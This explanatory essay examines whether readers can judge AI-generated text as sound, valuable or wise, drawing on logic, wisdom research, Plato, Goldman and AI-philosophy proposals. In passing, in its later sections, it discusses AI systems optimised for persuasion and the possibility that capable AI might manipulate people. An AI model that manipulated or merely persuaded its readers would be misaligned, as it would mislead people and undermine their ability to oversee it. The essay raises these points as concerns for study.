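# Can human judgement assess whether AI-generated text is sound, valuable or wise?

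## What is being judged when a text is called sound, valuable or wise?

AI-generated text is text worded mainly by a language model, an AI system that continues a piece of writing, even if a person guided or edited it. It now includes arguments, essays, philosophy and advice on health or money, and readers have to judge whether it is any good. One view is that they can judge this because they can reason philosophically themselves, and so can tell good thinking from bad, provided nobody hides where a text came from. Whether this is right depends first on what "good" means. A reader who approves of a text may mean that its reasoning holds and its claims are true (sound), that it is worth the time spent on it (valuable), or that it shows good judgement about what to do (wise). A person may be competent to judge one of these qualities but not another.

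A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, selects one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of human writing, adjusting its internal numbers a little after each batch of predictions. The trained model can plausibly continue almost any text, but it may continue a question with another question, so developers train it further to give good answers. In the classic method, people choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Other AI systems now do much of the rating, and a computer can often check answers in mathematics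 and programming. Essays and advice mostly cannot be checked this way, so training on them depends on raters' approval, which they may give to an answer that only seems good.

### Soundness

Logicians call a deductive argument valid when no argument of its form could have true premises and a false conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a sound argument as a valid one whose premises are all true. A reader who knows no medicine can see that this invented argument is valid: every medicine on sale without a prescription is safe at any dose; paracetamol is on sale without a prescription; therefore paracetamol is safe at any dose. Skill in reasoning is not enough to see that it is unsound, because the reader also has to know that an overdose of paracetamol can destroy the liver. Open Education Alberta's *Validity and Soundness*, a chapter of a logic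 textbook, likewise treats soundness as important but outside logic, since whether protozoa are animals, for example, is a question for biology.

Most arguments in essays and advice are meant to make their conclusions probable rather than guarantee them. University of Minnesota Libraries' *Part Five* calls such arguments inductive. An inductive argument is strong if its premises would make the conclusion likely if they were true. Textbooks usually call a strong argument cogent if its premises are also true.

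Strength is harder to check than validity, because new information can destroy it. Suppose that nine in ten people with a certain rash recover within a week, and that Anna has the rash. She will probably recover within a week. But if we learn that she takes drugs that suppress her immune system, the argument may be worthless, even though both of its premises are still true. Adding a premise cannot make a valid argument invalid. Anyone judging an inductive argument therefore has to consider what relevant information it leaves out, which they cannot learn from the text alone.

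The encyclopedia ties the deductive standard to the author's intention that the premises guarantee the conclusion. When a language model produced the wording, it is unclear whether anybody intended this, so the reader has to choose the standard from the words themselves. For example, "it follows that" implies a guarantee and "this suggests" doesn't, so the same reasoning can fail when it uses the first phrase but be respectable when it uses the second.

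Strictly, one false premise makes an argument unsound. People who call a whole essay sound usually use the word more loosely, to mean that the reasoning holds and the claims it rests on are true. In this looser sense, an essay with forty claims can still be sound if two are false, as long as neither is important to the conclusion.

### Value

A text can be sound and still not be worth reading. A 2,000-word essay could prove that a shop which spends more than it takes in, and has no savings or credit, will run out of money, but no shopkeeper would learn anything from it.

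An unsound text can still be valuable. Imagine a report that blames a new timetable for a fall in a town's bus passengers, on the ground that the fall began in the month the timetable changed. The fall actually began six months earlier, so the main argument fails. But the report also mentions that the last bus now leaves five minutes before the evening shift at the hospital ends. Nobody at the bus company had noticed this, and they can fix it in an afternoon.

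A text is valuable if it is new, important or useful, and each of these depends on something outside the text. Usefulness depends on the reader, so a clear explanation of compound interest is useful to a student but not to a banker. Novelty depends on what other people have already written, so only someone who knows the field can judge it. Novelty is especially hard to judge in text from language models, because they are trained on so much earlier writing that a point that seems original to the reader may be a standard one reworded.

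In *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, Cotton-Barratt announced $25,000 in prizes and four judging criteria. Judges would ask whether an entry took up an important part of the topic; whether it contained good analysis or valuable new ideas; whether it was clear, succinct and suitably careful in its claims to knowledge; and whether it offered something they were excited to see other people build on. Because the second criterion requires good analysis or valuable new ideas, but not both, an entry with a good idea and a flawed argument could still meet it. The last criterion is partly a forecast, and it may take years to learn whether anyone does build on an essay.

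### Wisdom as psychologists measure it

Wisdom looks like the least measurable of the three, yet psychologists at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin have been scoring it since the 1980s. Baltes and Staudinger (2000), in *Wisdom*, define it as expertise in the conduct and meaning of life. In their method, the Berlin wisdom paradigm, a participant hears about a difficult problem in the life of an invented person and thinks aloud about it. The researchers transcribe the recording, and trained raters score the transcript from 1 to 7 on five criteria:

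- rich factual knowledge about life, such as how people behave, how lives usually run and how institutions work;
- rich procedural knowledge, such as how to weigh goals against each other, handle a conflict, or tell when advice is welcome;
- lifespan contextualism, which means seeing a problem in the light of the person's age, history and culture;
- relativism of values, which means recognising that other people have different priorities, without concluding that anything goes;
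- recognition and management of uncertainty, which includes acting sensibly on incomplete information as well as admitting that it is incomplete.

A transcript counts as wise only if it scores high on all five criteria, for instance above 5 points on each. One of the problems concerns a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away. A low-scoring participant called the idea crazy and said that someone must tell her it is impossible. A high-scoring participant agreed that marriage at 15 is generally bad, but wondered whether the girl was terminally ill, had just lost her parents or lived in another culture or period, and thought about how to talk to her given her emotional state. This participant never recommended anything, at least in the abbreviated answer that Baltes and Staudinger print.

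That is consistent with how the raters learned to score, which Staudinger, Smith and Baltes (1994) describe in *Manual for the Assessment of Wisdom-Related Knowledge*. The project usually recruited raters through newspaper advertisements for people who often gave advice and had experience of evaluating texts. The raters practised the scale on vehicles for hauling heavy cargo, then on fairy tales. They were warned against being too lenient, avoiding the ends of the scale, letting one text influence the score of the next, favouring a speaker who resembled them, and treating a longer text as a better one. Each pair of raters then received a single criterion and knew nothing of the other four. Together they worked out an ideal answer to a practice problem, such as one about Joyce, a 60-year-old widow who has just opened a business when she hears that her son is on his own with two small children.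 The trainer had to make sure that they scored the considerations and justifications in an answer, regardless of which decision it favoured. Training for all the criteria took six or seven days.

Baltes and Staudinger report that many people reach a high consensus in their ratings after some training, and they call the reliability of the ratings "very satisfactory", but they give no coefficient for agreement between raters. The correlations they report are between the five criteria (.50 to .77), so an answer that does well on one tends to do well on the rest, and between adults' scores on tests 12 months apart (.65 to .94). Under the manual, training ends only when the raters agree with the project team's own scores for sample answers and can explain them. Such agreement shows that ordinary people can learn to apply a shared standard to a text. It is much weaker evidence that the standard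 is the right one, and it tells us little about how far untrained readers would agree. Baltes and Staudinger also list being easy to recognise among the traditional properties of wisdom, which seems at odds with giving raters a week of training.

The standard has some outside support. A panel of non-psychologists nominated 21 public figures as wise without using the Berlin definition. The nominees scored at least as well as clinical psychologists, the professional group that had outscored comparable adults in earlier studies. But Baltes and Staudinger said in 2000 that they had almost no evidence on whether people who score well manage their own lives better, or whether others seek them out for advice.

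A second account came from a July 2019 meeting of wisdom researchers in Toronto and a survey of scientists in the field. In *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World*, Grossmann and colleagues (2020) concluded that the various approaches converge on metacognition (thinking about and managing one's own thinking) in the service of moral aims. A blog summary, Progress Focused's *A common model of wisdom* (2020), lists three such aims: balancing one's own interests with those of others, pursuing truth, and an orientation towards shared humanity.

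These researchers call the relevant kind of metacognition perspectival. *Imagining and building wise machines*, a 2026 article by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, including Grossmann, illustrates it with Daphne, a world-class cardiologist. She sees that she does not understand her patient's symptoms, asks a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better, considers whether his expertise fits this unusual case, and then adopts his view. Checking a sum is also metacognition, but a sum has one right answer. Johnson and colleagues reserve wisdom for problems that calculation cannot solve, for example because the values at stake share no common scale or because nobody can list the possible outcomes. The aim is then to see the situation as clearly as possible by weighing competing interpretations of it. Someone judging whether a text is wise therefore cannot check it against a single right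 answer.

The two accounts overlap heavily on uncertainty and on other people's values, but they differ in where they put morality. Baltes and Staudinger had treated good intentions as something that accompanies practically all five criteria, and were considering whether to make them explicit. In the newer model, good intentions are half of the definition, and *A Common Model is Essential for a Cumulative Science of Wisdom*, a reply to commentators, calls that half "moral aspirations". This is a problem for anyone who has only the text, because a reader can see whether advice weighs everybody's interests but can't tell from the words alone whether anyone had moral aspirations in producing it.

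### Can a text alone be wise?

Aristotle would have found it odd to call a text wise, because in the *Nicomachean Ethics* practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, is a settled state of a person, who deliberates well about what is good for human beings and acts on it. It depends on experience, because action concerns particular cases. He observes that young people can become good at geometry, but nobody thinks them practically wise. Practical wisdom also depends on character, since a merely clever person can find the means to any goal, even a bad one, whereas a practically wise person has good goals as well. Cotton-Barratt draws a similar contrast when describing a plan that is smart but not wise, in which each step follows cleverly from the one before but the plan ends up working against its purpose.

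On this view, a text cannot itself be wise. But the Berlin researchers thought their criteria could apply to constitutions, religious works and biographies as well as to people's spoken answers. *Wisdom Reconsidered* (2025), a year-long study of 499 people, gives their position some support because it treats wisdom as a process that shifts with context, not as a fixed trait. If that is right, it makes sense to ask whether a particular piece of thinking was wise without first judging how wise the thinker is.

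But the same finding makes the situation matter more, and a text on its own lacks that situation. Johnson and colleagues mention two pieces of folk wisdom that give opposite advice, "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost". Wisdom is knowing which one applies today. A longer text can do better by giving separate advice for the case where Joyce's son has asked for help and the case where she only feels that she ought to offer it, but somebody still has to see which case holds. The Berlin interviewers asked participants what else they would need to know about Joyce and then declined to tell them. That was reasonable in a test, but it would be absurd for a friend to do the same. A chatbot can ask such questions and use the answers, although it learns only what the person thinks to mention.

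It seems fair to call a text wise in a limited sense if it shows good judgement about a case as described, including what is uncertain and how the case looks to the other people involved. Whether it is wise advice for the reader also depends on how well the description fits the reader's life, which often only the reader can check.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a decision made under uncertainty was wise, because chance also affects the outcome. The results of many similar decisions would be better evidence, but one reader rarely has access to them. The table sets out what each verdict requires of a judge.

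| Verdict | Logic | Factual knowledge | Knowledge of the field | Knowledge of the person advised | Time for results to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Strong (the premises make the conclusion probable) | Yes | Yes, to weigh the odds | Often, to notice missing evidence | If the conclusion is about that person | No |
| Sound or cogent | Yes | Yes, for every premise | If the premises are specialised | If a premise is about that person | If a premise is a forecast |
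| Valuable | Some, though a flawed argument can still be valuable | Some | Yes, to tell new from old | Yes, to judge usefulness to them | Often, for usefulness and influence |
| Wise | Yes | Yes, about how lives go | If the problem is a technical one | Yes | Helpful, but one outcome proves little |

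## Does being able to reason make a person able to judge reasoning, even reasoning better than their own?

In 2025 members of The Philosophy Forum, an online discussion board, argued about whether and how to use AI in philosophy. One member, posting as Fire Ologist, claimed that humans can tell whether AI-generated content is valuable, sound or wise because they can do philosophy. On this view, nobody has a reason to refuse to look at such content as long as people don't lie about where it came from. That condition matters because language models make errors, and a reader who doesn't know that a model wrote a text won't know to check everything in it.

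Fire Ologist made the claim in a couple of sentences. Written out as an argument, it needs something like these steps:

1. People can do philosophy, which means that they can construct and criticise arguments.
2. Anyone who can produce reasoning can also judge reasoning.
3. Whether a text is sound, valuable or wise depends on the reasoning in it.
4. Readers know when a text comes from AI, so they know to check it.
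5. Therefore people can tell whether AI-generated text is sound, valuable or wise.

Premise 1 is true in the same sense as "people can play the violin". Some do it well and many have never tried, so the argument may show only that some people can judge philosophy. Premise 3 is partly false, because soundness also depends on facts, and a reader can't learn by reasoning alone what a paracetamol overdose does to the liver. Premise 4 depends on other people's honesty. Even when it is true, knowing that a text needs checking helps only readers who can check it.

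The argument therefore depends mainly on premise 2, which has some truth to it. Writing an argument involves judging it, because the writer has to notice when a drafted step does not follow and cross it out. Anyone who reasons well must therefore have some ability to tell good steps from bad ones. But people can correct only the mistakes they notice. Someone who regularly assumes that if two things rise together, one must cause the other, will make the same assumption when a chatbot's answer relies on it.

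Premise 2 also doesn't specify the level of the reasoning. A club chess player can choose decent moves and criticise other club players, but often can't tell which of two grandmasters has the better position. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a July 2026 guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog estimates that current AI models answer philosophical questions less well than doctoral students but better than most undergraduates. This is one blogger's impression, but if it is even roughly right, the argument needs a stronger premise for most readers, that being able to reason at one level lets a person judge reasoning at a higher one.

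### Plato's doctor and Meno's question

In Plato's *Charmides*, Critias defines temperance, the virtue of a sensible and self-controlled person, as knowledge of knowledge, which lets its owner tell what he and others do and do not know. Socrates grants for the sake of argument that such knowledge exists, then asks what use it would be. He argues that we know health through medicine, harmony through music and building through the builder's art, so someone who had only knowledge of knowledge might perceive that a man knows something, but not what he knows.

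Socrates then applies this to doctors. Medicine differs from other sciences in its subject, health and disease. To find out whether a man is really a doctor, we have to judge whether what he says about health and disease is true and whether he treats people correctly, which takes medical knowledge. So the temperate man cannot tell a doctor from someone who pretends to be one or wrongly believes he is one. Only a doctor can do that, just as craftsmen can recognise others in their own craft.

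General skill in reasoning is a lot like Critias's knowledge of knowledge, so Socrates's argument suggests that it will not be enough to judge a text about medicine, tax or engineering. Socrates overstates his case, because a layperson can catch a fake doctor who contradicts himself or whose patients keep dying. But a careful fake stays consistent, and a reader who has only an essay can't see its author's results.

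Socrates then suggests a smaller benefit. A person with knowledge of knowledge might learn other subjects more easily and question people more effectively about the subjects he has learned. The same seems roughly true of reasoning skill. A nurse who has studied logic will probably get more out of a medical article than one who hasn't, but a logician who knows no medicine may get less out of it than either nurse.

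Fire Ologist could reply that philosophy is different because we all practise it. If so, readers of AI-written philosophy are fellow craftsmen, and Socrates has conceded that craftsmen can judge each other. This reply is fair, but it does not cover the many AI-generated texts that depend on specialist facts. Socrates also does not discuss whether an apprentice can judge a master.

Plato raised a more general difficulty in the *Meno*. Haslanger quotes two versions of it in *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry*, a handout for a philosophy course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the first, Meno asks how Socrates can look for the definition of virtue when he does not know at all what virtue is, and how he would recognise the definition if he came across it. In the second, Socrates restates the problem as a dilemma: a man cannot search for what he knows, because he already has it,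 or for what he doesn't know, because he doesn't know what to look for. The restatement omits Meno's question about recognition. That question matters most to someone using a chatbot, because the chatbot has done the searching and the person only has to decide whether to accept the result.

One answer to Meno is that people can know how to test an answer before they have it. Later in the dialogue Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet for an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry, and asks for the side of a square with twice the area. The boy guesses four feet, then three, and sees each time that he is wrong, because those squares have areas of sixteen and nine square feet instead of eight. Socrates then draws the diagonal of the original square, and the boy agrees that a square built on it has the right area, recognising an answer that he could not produce. Socrates takes this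 as evidence that the soul remembers things from before birth. A more modest explanation is that the boy could already work out the area of any square put in front of him.

People can't settle what virtue is by a calculation of this kind, but they can still reject some wrong answers. Suppose someone defines honesty as never saying anything false. Even without a better definition, anyone can object that an actor playing a murderer says false things all evening without being dishonest. But a definition that survives every objection one reader thinks of may still be wrong.

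### What a novice can go on

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces his own problem back to the *Charmides*. A novice hears two supposed experts disagree and has to decide which of them to believe, without the time, money or ability to become an expert first. The philosopher John Hardwig had written that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman thinks that this is too pessimistic, and he discusses five kinds of evidence that a novice might have:

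- the arguments that each expert gives, including their criticisms of each other;
- agreement from other experts;
- assessments of the experts by people qualified to assess them, including degrees and other credentials;
- evidence of interests and biases;
- the experts' track records.

The arguments are the only item on the list that a reader can find in the text itself, but Goldman is cautious about how well a novice can judge them. He calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the field of expertise and the novice cannot tell whether it is true. Much of an expert's argument is usually esoteric. The novice will also struggle to judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, and often doesn't know what objections exist. So it is hard for a novice to see for themselves that an argument is good and accept its conclusion on that basis.

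Goldman thinks a novice can sometimes infer indirectly which of two experts knows more. If one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of the other's evidence and the other offers none, the novice can reasonably take this as a sign that the first knows more, even without being able to tell whether the rebuttals are correct. Goldman also mentions quick, smooth replies as a much weaker sign, but warns that skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce them without knowing the subject. A reader of a single AI-generated essay usually has no opposing expert to compare it with, so even this indirect evidence is often missing.

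Agreement from other experts helps only if they are at least partly independent, and Goldman uses probability theory to show why. Let X(H) mean that expert X believes a hypothesis H, and Y(H) that expert Y believes it. The more probable their shared belief would be if H were true than if H were false, the more it supports H. The ratio of those two probabilities is

[P(X(H) | H) ÷ P(X(H) | not-H)] × [P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) ÷ P(Y(H) | X(H) and not-H)].

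The left-hand bracket is the support that X provides alone, and the right-hand bracket is what Y adds. If X accepts 80% of true hypotheses and 20% of false ones, the left-hand bracket is 4, so a novice who began at even odds should become 80% confident in H. If Y is equally reliable and forms opinions independently, the right-hand bracket is also 4, and confidence rises to about 94%. But if Y repeats whatever X believes, the right-hand bracket is 1 and confidence stays at 80%. Confidence also stays at 80% if Y follows X only 40% of the time, provided that Y is no more likely to do so when X is right, and adding a thousand such followers would not raise it.

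Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs to show how interests can affect conclusions. Studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those sponsored by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole field is harder for a novice to detect, because the other experts and the people who award credentials may share it.

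Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of all. He argues that a novice who cannot judge an expert's current answer may still be able to judge earlier ones, because a statement that only experts can assess at one time can be easy for anyone to check at another. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see. Similarly, a car owner who cannot repair an engine can tell that a mechanic's repair worked. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things, where there are too many possible answers for lucky guesses, must know something that the novice does not.

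Goldman concludes that novices are not helpless, but that their situation is often daunting. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a more sceptical reply, agrees with him that it is extremely unpromising for novices to try to settle the disputed issue themselves, because experts have a significant edge from their training.

This fits poorly with premise 2. Most of what Goldman offers a novice is evidence about the people who make the claims, and using it well takes reasoning, but not the ability to see whether an argument is sound. The kind of evidence he favours most, track records, is also hard to apply to a philosophical essay by a language model. A mechanic's customers eventually find out whether the car starts, but it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for an essay on free will.

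### When checking is easier than doing

Someone who accepts all this might still defend premise 2 by arguing that people can often recognise good work they could never have done. This is clearly true in some areas. A difficult sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid in a few minutes by confirming that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once and that the printed clues are still in place. A grid that passes is correct, no matter who or what filled it in.

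A formal proof is similar. Every line must be an axiom, an assumption, or the result of applying a permitted rule to earlier lines. Finding a proof can take years and a lot of imagination, but checking one only requires going through it line by line, so computer programs can do it. In both cases, everyone agrees on the test beforehand, each step of the test is easy, and passing it is all that correctness requires.

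Even then, checking work is easy only compared with producing it, and people usually make that comparison by imagining one person doing both. With AI-generated text, a person checks what a machine produced quickly and with little effort. Leontiskos, another member of The Philosophy Forum, complained of being able to generate a thousand pages of AI "philosophy" in a few minutes. Nobody can check that many pages that quickly, so a reader who can judge each page may still fall behind.

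Parts of philosophy do resemble a formal proof. *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?* identifies proofs as a promising use of AI in moral philosophy, but predicts that AI will be relatively bad at most other work in the field because philosophy is hard to train for. A proof might show that three attractive moral principles contradict one another. Once someone has stated the principles precisely, a reader or a computer can check the proof. But people usually want to know which principle to give up, and the proof doesn't settle that.

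The rest of philosophy works differently. In a common method that Carlsmith describes in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, a philosopher proposes an analysis of a concept, such as that knowledge is justified true belief, and tests it against particular cases. Suppose a clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago and you glance at it now. You form a true belief about the time, and you have good reason for it, but most people would say you don't know what time it is. The philosopher then adjusts the analysis, or sometimes rejects the intuition, until principles and judgements about cases fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium.

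The clock example is some evidence that people can recognise good philosophical ideas they couldn't have produced. Few people would have thought of it, but many find it convincing once they hear it. Judging the end result of philosophical reflection is harder, because philosophers can reach different equilibria and disagree about which is best. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here only for himself, compares this with forecasting. Nobody can check a long-range forecast when it is made, but we can grade short-range or old forecasts and learn which methods work. Philosophy, and especially ethics, never provides this feedback. We can observe which views philosophers come to agree on, but not whether those views are right.

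In Newcomb's problem, people disagree even about how to check whether a choice is right. You can take a closed box alone or take it together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. People who take one box nearly always leave with $1 million, and people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. Two-boxers argue that the money is already in place when you choose, so taking both gets you $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains. A commenter on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a blog post of April 2026, was astonished to have met someone who admitted that one-boxers do better on average and still argued for taking both. Another replied that this is practically part of the problem's description, so anyone surprised that two-boxers admit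 it has probably misunderstood them. Both sides agree that one-boxers end up richer, but they disagree about whether that is the test of a rational choice.

Carlsmith also takes seriously the possibility that some philosophical questions, particularly in ethics, have no objectively correct answer. The aim would then be to extend our concepts in ways that we would endorse on reflection. Human judgement would matter more in this case, because human attitudes would partly determine what counts as a good answer. But this does not make a reader's first reaction reliable, since people can be wrong about what they would endorse after thinking for longer. He adds that even after longer thought, different people might endorse different things.

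### Graders who train their successors

Bentham's Bulldog argues that people generally recognise good philosophy more easily than they produce it, and relies on this in a plan for getting AI systems to do philosophy better than people can. For example, it is easier to know that Derek Parfit, a very influential British moral philosopher, did excellent work than to do philosophy at his level.

The Parfit example is weaker than it looks, because most people who know that he was good also know that he spent his career at Oxford and that other philosophers have discussed his books for decades. Someone who had never read a page of Parfit could conclude that he was good from his credentials and other experts' agreement. A better test would be to have readers rank unsigned arguments of known quality, but in philosophy somebody would first have to establish that quality.

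Under the plan, human philosophers design tests and grade the answers of AI systems, and developers modify the systems to do better. If philosophers can recognise work somewhat above their own level, this should eventually produce systems that are somewhat better than most philosophers. Each generation of systems then grades the next. The graders are supposed to reward good reasoning rather than agreement with their own views, much as the Berlin wisdom researchers told their raters to ignore which decision an answer favoured. Bentham's Bulldog allows that a conclusion can be bad enough to count against the reasoning, as when someone concludes that the Earth is flat.

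Bentham's Bulldog raises several doubts about this. Philosophers might become equally good in a formal sense and still disagree, so that the ideal follower of Kant is no better or worse than the ideal utilitarian. Careful reflection might make beliefs more consistent without correcting mistaken starting points. And beyond some level of competence, people might no longer be better at recognising good philosophy than at doing it, though Bentham's Bulldog would find it "a bit surprising" if this happened abruptly.

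The reply to the first two doubts is that people already have philosophical knowledge that goes beyond consistency. They know, for example, that the external world is real and, plausibly, that average utilitarianism (which ranks outcomes by average wellbeing) is false. Evolution did not select our ancestors for answering such questions correctly, so this knowledge seems to be a by-product of general intelligence, and AI systems might acquire it in the same way. The example of the external world is persuasive, but the one about average utilitarianism will not convince anyone who doubts that philosophers can recognise right answers, because it assumes that they have recognised one.

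Goldman's definitions also give reason to doubt the graders at the bottom of the ladder, who certainly know the arguments but may not know the answers. In his strong sense, an expert has an unusually large number of true beliefs about the main questions of a field. In a weaker sense, an expert only needs to know the arguments and what other specialists think of them. Two philosophers who hold opposite views on most of the main questions cannot both be experts in the strong sense, and outsiders may have no way of telling which of them is.

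Errors could also accumulate. If each generation independently had an illustrative 95% chance of correctly identifying better successors, the chance of ten generations in a row succeeding would be about 60%. In chess, somebody would notice a bad grader because the grader's pupils would start losing games, but in philosophy the next grader may share the mistake and reward it.

As a safeguard, Bentham's Bulldog suggests developing several systems and trusting them where they agree. This is sensible, but Goldman's point about followers applies. Systems that learned from the same books, and whose graders liked the same sort of argument, might agree whether or not the conclusion was true. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they reached the conclusion in different ways and would probably have disagreed if it were false.

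Bentham's Bulldog describes another plan, which they attribute to the researcher Carl Shulman and consider arguably the most promising. It avoids grading philosophy. Developers would build several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or general rules for forming beliefs. One might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, another to simple theories, and a third to close agreement with the data. The developers would compare the AIs on questions that people can check, in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then put philosophical questions to the most successful ones and trust the answers.

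This is Goldman's argument from track records applied to methods. A novice could follow it, because nobody has to judge whether a piece of philosophy is good. The weak point is the step from checkable questions to uncheckable ones. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the best methods might differ between the two, or that ethics might require starting with the right intuitions, but replies that superintelligent systems would presumably lack common human biases, such as our failure to respond to the scale of a problem, and that a mixture of the best constitutions would reduce the risk from the quirks of any one. Still, a test can only separate methods that give different results on it. Two surgeons may have identical records with broken hips and hold opposite views on assisted dying, and a patient can't use those records to decide which view to accept.

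Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that AI systems could in principle answer important moral questions correctly, and that AIs will probably come closer to the truth than humans even if they don't reach it. Neither claim implies that a human reader could confirm an answer by reading the argument for it.

### Six fingers and bad arguments

Wei Dai (2024) is less hopeful in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*. Dai, who describes himself as self-taught in both AI and philosophy, had been using an image generator that made beautiful landscapes but terrible hands, with six fingers or two thumbs. He expected developers to solve this eventually, because anyone can see that a hand is wrong, which makes feedback quick and easy to get, and developers can always take more photographs of hands. Philosophy, he argues, is difficult for AI for the same reasons as hands, including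 a shortage of good training examples, but people cannot easily tell how well an AI is doing at it, lack an explicit understanding of what good philosophy involves, and cannot quickly produce more of it.

A commenter suggested that the landscapes might be just as bad as the hands, and that people aren't sensitive enough to notice. Dai and others disputed this about the images, but the worry is harder to dismiss when applied to philosophy. If readers found AI-written arguments impressive, it could be because the arguments were good, or because readers are worse at spotting a bad inference than an extra finger.

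Dai later reported that image generators had become much better at drawing hands, but that leading models still could not count the fingers in a picture. Shown an image with eight fingers in total, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered ten, and ChatGPT 4o answered twelve. These models are now old, and the systems that drew hands were not necessarily the ones that miscounted fingers. But the result is a warning for the ladder plan, because it shows that AI can get better at producing something without getting equally good at checking it.

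Another commenter thought Dai was worrying too much. They argued that people would notice if AI systems were incompetent at philosophy and would not hand power to them, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at maths. And if the problem was that philosophy is hard to evaluate, they said, the same is true of economic policy, where an AI might also recommend something that looks good and isn't. Dai replied that societies can probably recover from bad economic policies. He was more afraid of permanent mistakes, such as people using future technology to lock in their present values. He also feared that developers would optimise AI for persuasion, and that people would not know how to defend themselves against bad but persuasive philosophical arguments. He was "pretty uncertain" about many of the details and thought the uncertainty itself left a lot of room for risk.

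The comparison with mathematics seems to me to support Dai only partly, because people do notice gross incompetence in philosophy. They are much less likely to be able to tell a good argument from a subtly bad one, which is the distinction that would matter once AI systems were competent enough for people to consider trusting them.

Carlsmith notes that people often get philosophical questions wrong without serious consequences, whether the question is if a hot dog is a sandwich or if a remark was dishonest. He thinks we need to take the next few steps well rather than certify every answer in advance, and that well-behaved AI systems can often ask us when they are unsure. He makes an exception for manipulation, because to avoid it, a very capable AI would have to apply the concept correctly in situations that people don't understand. We could not safely rely on later AI systems to help with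 this problem, because they might already be manipulating us.

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* sets out a more direct challenge to Dai. Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, holds that philosophy is a science, though not a natural one, and differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other. In his view, it advances through many researchers' small contributions, and its methods overlap heavily with those of other fields. If he is right, AI systems that can do mathematics and natural science should also be able to do philosophy. The post treats Dai's view as more likely, though without much confidence. A reply points out that mathematics has logic and set theory, and science has at least an idealised formal theory of prediction, while philosophy has nothing comparable.

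Williamson's view would encourage people who want to build AI philosophers, but it gives little support to Fire Ologist's argument. Being able to reason doesn't qualify a person to referee a chemistry paper. If philosophy is a science like the others, judging it well takes training in philosophy, and readers without that training face the problem Socrates raised of how to tell a doctor from a pretender.

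## How reliable are people, including philosophers, when they judge arguments?

Judging philosophy well may take training, but training may not be enough. Researchers have tested trained and untrained people on arguments and papers whose origin was not in question. Some judges accepted a conclusion that didn't follow. Some disagreed with equally qualified judges about how good a piece of work was. Others gave a verdict that depended on something irrelevant, such as which case they had read first. These failures need separating because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

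### Logic and belief

In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) tested students at Plymouth Polytechnic. Most of the students read passages of about 80 words, written like current affairs articles, and said whether a conclusion followed logically if everything in the passage was true. Each passage contained the two premises of a syllogism, an argument that connects two categories through a third. The researchers chose topics where swapping the two terms of the conclusion turned a statement people believe into one they doubt. The table gives an example about cigarettes for each of the four kinds of problem, and the percentage of students in each experiment who accepted arguments of that kind across all topics.

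| Kind | Premises | Conclusion | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64) | Experiment 3 (32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are inexpensive, and some addictive things are inexpensive | Some addictive things are not cigarettes | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are inexpensive, and some cigarettes are inexpensive | Some cigarettes are not addictive | 46% | 62% | 53% |
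| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are inexpensive, and some cigarettes are inexpensive | Some addictive things are not cigarettes | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are inexpensive, and some addictive things are inexpensive | Some cigarettes are not addictive | 8% | 13% | 6% |

Most students accepted the invalid argument with the believable conclusion. Its premises imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, but every addictive thing could still be an expensive cigarette, which would make the conclusion false. In the first experiment, students accepted this kind of argument exactly as often as a valid argument with a believable conclusion.

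When logic and belief favoured the same answer, students were right about 92%, 87% and 92% of the time in the three experiments. When the two conflicted, they were right 27%, 48% and 43% of the time, while guessing would have scored 50%. For the third experiment, the researchers rewrote the instructions to stress that students should answer yes only if the conclusion followed from the passage, and repeated this at the end. Two thirds still accepted the invalid but believable arguments.

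People have some excuse for rejecting a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion. If the conclusion really is false, at least one premise must be false too, so the argument is unsound. In ordinary life, soundness matters more than validity. But this doesn't excuse accepting an argument whose conclusion doesn't follow.

Psychologists call this pattern belief bias. *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, by Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, describes two main explanations. People may check the logic only when they find the conclusion unbelievable, or they may misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. Evans and his co-authors doubted that selective checking was the main cause, because students who did consider the premises were still biased. In recordings of some students thinking aloud about invalid arguments with believable conclusions,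 those who talked only about the conclusion accepted it 73% of the time. Those who worked from the premises to the conclusion accepted it 54% of the time, but only about a quarter of the recordings showed this approach. *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* (Robison and Unsworth, 2016) found the bias again among 157 participants, who were slower and less accurate when logic and belief conflicted.

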